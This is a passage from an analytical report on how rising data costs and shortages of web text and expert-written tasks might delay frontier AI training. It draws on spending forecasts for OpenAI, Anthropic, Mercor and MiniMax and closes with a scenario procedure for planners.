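The 2.4-fold rate (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* estimates the hardware and energy costs of final training runs for 45 models. This is the longest series available, but it ends in 2024 and leaves out the cost of experiments.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives newer rates. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Both companies' growth rates include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may have grown more slowly.

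OpenAI appears to expect slower growth in training spending after 2028. The Decoder reports that the company expects training to cost nearly $440 billion through 2030. OpenAI's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 add up to about $218 billion, using OODA Loop's figure for 2028. That leaves roughly $110 billion a year for 2029 and 2030, less than in 2028 (derived). The 2028 figure may cover a broader category of research computing than the others, so the apparent slowdown could be an accounting difference.

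The supply of chips is another reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their computing power while the world's total tripled each year, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. To keep quadrupling, they would then need worldwide capital spending on AI, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

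### Whether investors would keep paying

The delay formula takes budget growth as given, but higher data prices could lead investors to reduce it. Suppose a developer expects a $10 billion training programme to bring in $12 billion. If data is 5% of the cost, doubling its price still leaves a profit of $1.5 billion. If data is 30% of the cost, doubling its price raises the total to $13 billion and the programme loses money. The developer might then cancel it, which would cause a delay much longer than 3.6 months.

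OpenAI could easily absorb a doubling of its data costs. Interpolating its forecasts gives data spending of about $1.5 billion in 2026, so a doubling would add the equivalent of 6% of the $25 billion in cash that The Decoder says the company expects to burn this year. OpenAI had raised that cash-burn forecast by $8 billion in about six months and was still negotiating a funding round of more than $100 billion. In August 2026, Epoch AI also concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing.

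Investors in smaller developers are less able to cover higher data costs. Epoch AI's accounts for MiniMax show revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. An extra $20 million for data would have equalled more than a third of that revenue.

### When money cannot buy enough text

In a shortage, a lab can't get enough data even if it has the money. The usual estimate of how much public text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of text per page and about four bytes per token.

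| Source | Trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages outside search indexes | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | Not given |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | Not given |

Much of this text is of little use, but developers can train on the rest more than once. Villalobos and colleagues judged that 10–40% of deduplicated web text was good enough for training, and that repeating it could be as useful as having three to five times as much text. If we assume 20% and a factor of four, the indexed web provides the equivalent of about 400 trillion useful tokens (derived). In their summary, they estimate around 300 trillion.

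At the time of this projection, the largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, a single dataset would match the whole useful stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This would happen sooner if developers trained models on much more text than is optimal for the models' size.

Fortune (2024) reports that the first version of the study, from 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026. The researchers have already pushed that date back, partly because developers had learned to make better use of the text they had, including by repeating it.

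By late 2026, pretraining had sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. OpenAI measured it on its own code, so other kinds of text might give a different result. Anthropic's loss, on a different dataset, fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, according to 凤凰网. These results show that any shortage of fresh text hasn't stopped progress, but not that fresh text is still plentiful, because larger models, synthetic data or better algorithms could all have contributed.

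The later dates could still be right. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of that size would process about 58 trillion tokens, almost exactly the 2026 value on Villalobos and colleagues' trend (derived). At the 640 tokens per active parameter of the largest K2-Horizon model, it would process about 330 trillion, roughly the entire useful stock. OpenAI hasn't published its ratio of tokens to parameters, and some of the operations may have been used for RL.

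A developer that used up the stock would gain little by waiting for the web to grow. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year, so it would take more than seven years to double, whereas a budget growing 2.4-fold a year doubles in under ten months.

Some languages are already short of text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If that share applies to tokens, the indexed web holds about 6.6 trillion Chinese tokens before filtering (derived), less than half the number the K2 Team used to pretrain its largest model. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

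### Shortages of experts and tasks

Unlike old web pages, expert tasks can be made to order, so supply is limited by how quickly vendors can find people to write them. 硅星人Pro reports that Mercor estimates frontier labs have obtained only 2–5% of the data they need. Mercor sells that data, and "need" is hard to define without a price. Taken literally, the estimate means supply has to grow 20- to 50-fold. If supply doubled every four months, as Mercor's revenue did in early 2026, that would take 17–23 months (derived).

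Narrow specialities could run out of people well before that. Mercor's vice-president Chirag Mahapatra told 硅星人Pro that building expert networks had become hard. Being good at Python is no longer enough, and the company must also check that a programmer can connect different tools inside a customer-management system.

An invented example shows how a shortage of specialists raises prices. Suppose a field has 2,000 specialists, 5% of them will write tasks for five hours a week, and each task takes ten hours. Over 50 weeks they produce 2,500 tasks. If doubling the pay persuades another 5% of the field to join, output rises to 5,000 tasks and the total bill quadruples. A lab that needs 20,000 tasks that year can't get them this way, because 40% of the field would have to take part.

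There is little sign yet that pay for the same specialist work has risen sharply, as it should have if experts were this scarce in every field. Demand in each field may also be limited. One model-training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000–100,000 good examples are enough to train a model quite well in some fields. At $2,000 each, those would cost $20–200 million a field (derived), which a large lab can afford if it can find enough experts to write them.

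### Will data become the main constraint?

Zhu and Kang expect high-quality human data to become the bottleneck for AI progress if current trends continue, because post-training depends on it and computing has been getting cheaper. Others say the limit has already arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human training data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's phrase "peak data". OpenMined, which develops tools for using private data, rejects the claim, noting that developers have relied mainly on the public web.

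*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence that data matters. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of training recipes and corpora, using one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better corpora cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain (derived).

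This is weaker support for the bottleneck view than it first appears. The newer corpora were better mainly because researchers scraped more of the web and filtered it better, which requires engineers' time and test runs rather than licence fees. Patel and Han add that large models may benefit less from careful filtering, and that better model designs helped mostly by making much larger training runs possible. They also say that the main source of pretraining gains could stall if synthetic data proves to be of limited use, which they didn't test.

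In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. According to 凤凰网, he also wrote in the article that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new records.

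At the chip speed and rent used earlier, the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was about 70 times that (derived), although much of it paid for serving customers. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on RL environments, as its leaders had discussed, that would equal the cost of about seven such training runs but only 2.5% of its annualised computing bill.

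Better data can look like algorithmic progress, so Kaplan's statement leaves open how much data matters. A lab that filters its corpus better or writes better RL tasks reaches the same score with fewer operations. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, according to Radar Digital. The gains must have come mostly from post-training, but we can't tell from the scores whether better tasks, more computing or better methods caused them. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, so tasks probably played some part.

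If human data were becoming the main constraint, labs should be spending a growing share of their budgets on it. Mercor's revenue fits that prediction up to mid-2026, growing about 11-fold a year, far faster than the labs' computing bills. But Mercor won some of that business from competitors. Its forecast for the second half of 2026 implies growth of about twofold a year, slower than the growth in computing spending at either OpenAI or Anthropic (derived). OpenAI's forecasts also show spending on data falling relative to spending on computing.

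But recorded spending could understate how much data constrains labs. A lab that can't find enough good tasks will spend little on them, even if it wants many more. Labs also record some data work as salaries. A source told 硅星人Pro that 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. If half of MiniMax's staff costs went on such work, counting that half would raise data's share of its expenses by about eight percentage points (derived).

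Automation could shift these costs again, from salaries to computing. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who notes that many past improvements to pretraining data are the kind automated researchers could find by training models on different corpora and comparing the results. Models already generate cheap environments for subjects such as mathematics, but they still write unreliable rubrics for the tasks labs pay most for. On current evidence, data is a minor cost for the largest labs, and a shortage of hard, well-graded tasks seems more likely to delay them than the price of data.

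### Who gains from higher prices

Large developers can spread a dataset's cost over more revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Over that year, a $500 million data bill would have fallen from 3.8% of revenue to about 1.2% (derived). MiniMax's revenue was running at about $71 million a year in 2025, so a $50 million bill would have taken about 70% of it.

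Higher prices favour the largest buyers if every developer needs the same data. These buyers can also afford exclusive contracts, which keep good tasks away from competitors. Their advantage is smaller when a vendor sells the same dataset to several labs.

Higher data prices favour followers that can copy a leading lab's model. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on expert data, and a rival gets half the benefit by training on $50 million of the leader's outputs. If the price of expert data doubles, the leader pays another $1 billion for the same data, while the rival's cost rises only if the leader charges more for its outputs or blocks access. The leader then has less reason to buy the data, although the rival still has to wait for the leader's model to be released.

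Vendors have gained mainly from volume so far. Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October, and by July 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $20 billion. Those valuations are about 27, 22 and 10 times its annualised revenue at the time (derived). The falling multiple suggests that investors expect slower growth, thinner margins or both. 硅星人Pro reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion in September.

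The share of a price rise that vendors keep depends on what is scarce. When experts are scarce, they can demand most of the increase. At Mercor's current split, contractors would receive about $67 of every extra $100. A vendor that owns a finished dataset that nobody else can supply keeps the whole increase, apart from any royalties it owes.

### A procedure for planners

1. Name the budget, and estimate data's share of it, including staff and generation compute if possible.
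2. Choose a price multiple for the same quality of data, and a growth rate for the budget.
3. Calculate the delay, then reduce it if tests show that the lab can use fewer items without losing much.
4. Check separately whether vendors can deliver the planned quantity in each important field.

The cases below apply the first three steps to a lab with a $10 billion budget, without any reduction for substitution.

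| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data share | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| New price of data | Half the old price | Twice | Five times |
| Yearly budget growth | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| Change in the bill (derived) | −$150 million | +$500 million | +$12 billion |
| Effect on timeline (derived) | 4 days earlier | 16 days later | 14 months later |

In the low case, models learn to build and check most tasks. The central case's data share is close to the ratio of data spending to computing spending that OpenAI forecasts for 2026. A doubling of prices is larger than any like-for-like increase in the available evidence. No frontier developer is known to spend 30% of its R&D budget on data. The high case would need something like a costly copyright ruling or a move to tasks that take experts 100 hours each.

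An unlikely high case can still account for most of the expected delay. If a planner gives the three cases illustrative probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the expected delay is about 50 days, and more than 80% of it comes from the high case. The planner would therefore learn more from checking whether the high case is realistic than from refining the central one.

The fourth step needs a separate calculation. Suppose a lab plans to use three times as many medical tasks next year, but qualified doctors can increase their output by only 50% a year. Reaching the planned quantity would take 2.7 years whatever the lab's budget, so medical training would fall 1.7 years behind schedule (derived), though the rest of the model might still be on time.

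Several indicators should lead a planner to change the cases:

- **Price for an identical order.** Buying the same kind of task, to the same standard, every six months separates a price rise from a change in what the lab buys. A rise of more than half in a year would justify a higher central multiple.
- **Late or incomplete deliveries.** If vendors miss deadlines or acceptance rates fall even after the lab raises its offer, the problem is a shortage, and the delay formula no longer applies.
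- **Data's share in company accounts.** A share above 10% of R&D spending at a large developer would make the high case more likely.
- **Quality of model-built tasks.** If models trained on them do as well on real work as models trained on expert tasks, the low case becomes more plausible.
- **Copyright rulings.** An appeals court decision against training a chatbot on lawfully acquired text would put a price on data that is now nearly free.
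- **Growth of computing budgets.** If growth falls from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the central delay rises from 16 days to 98 without any further change in data prices.
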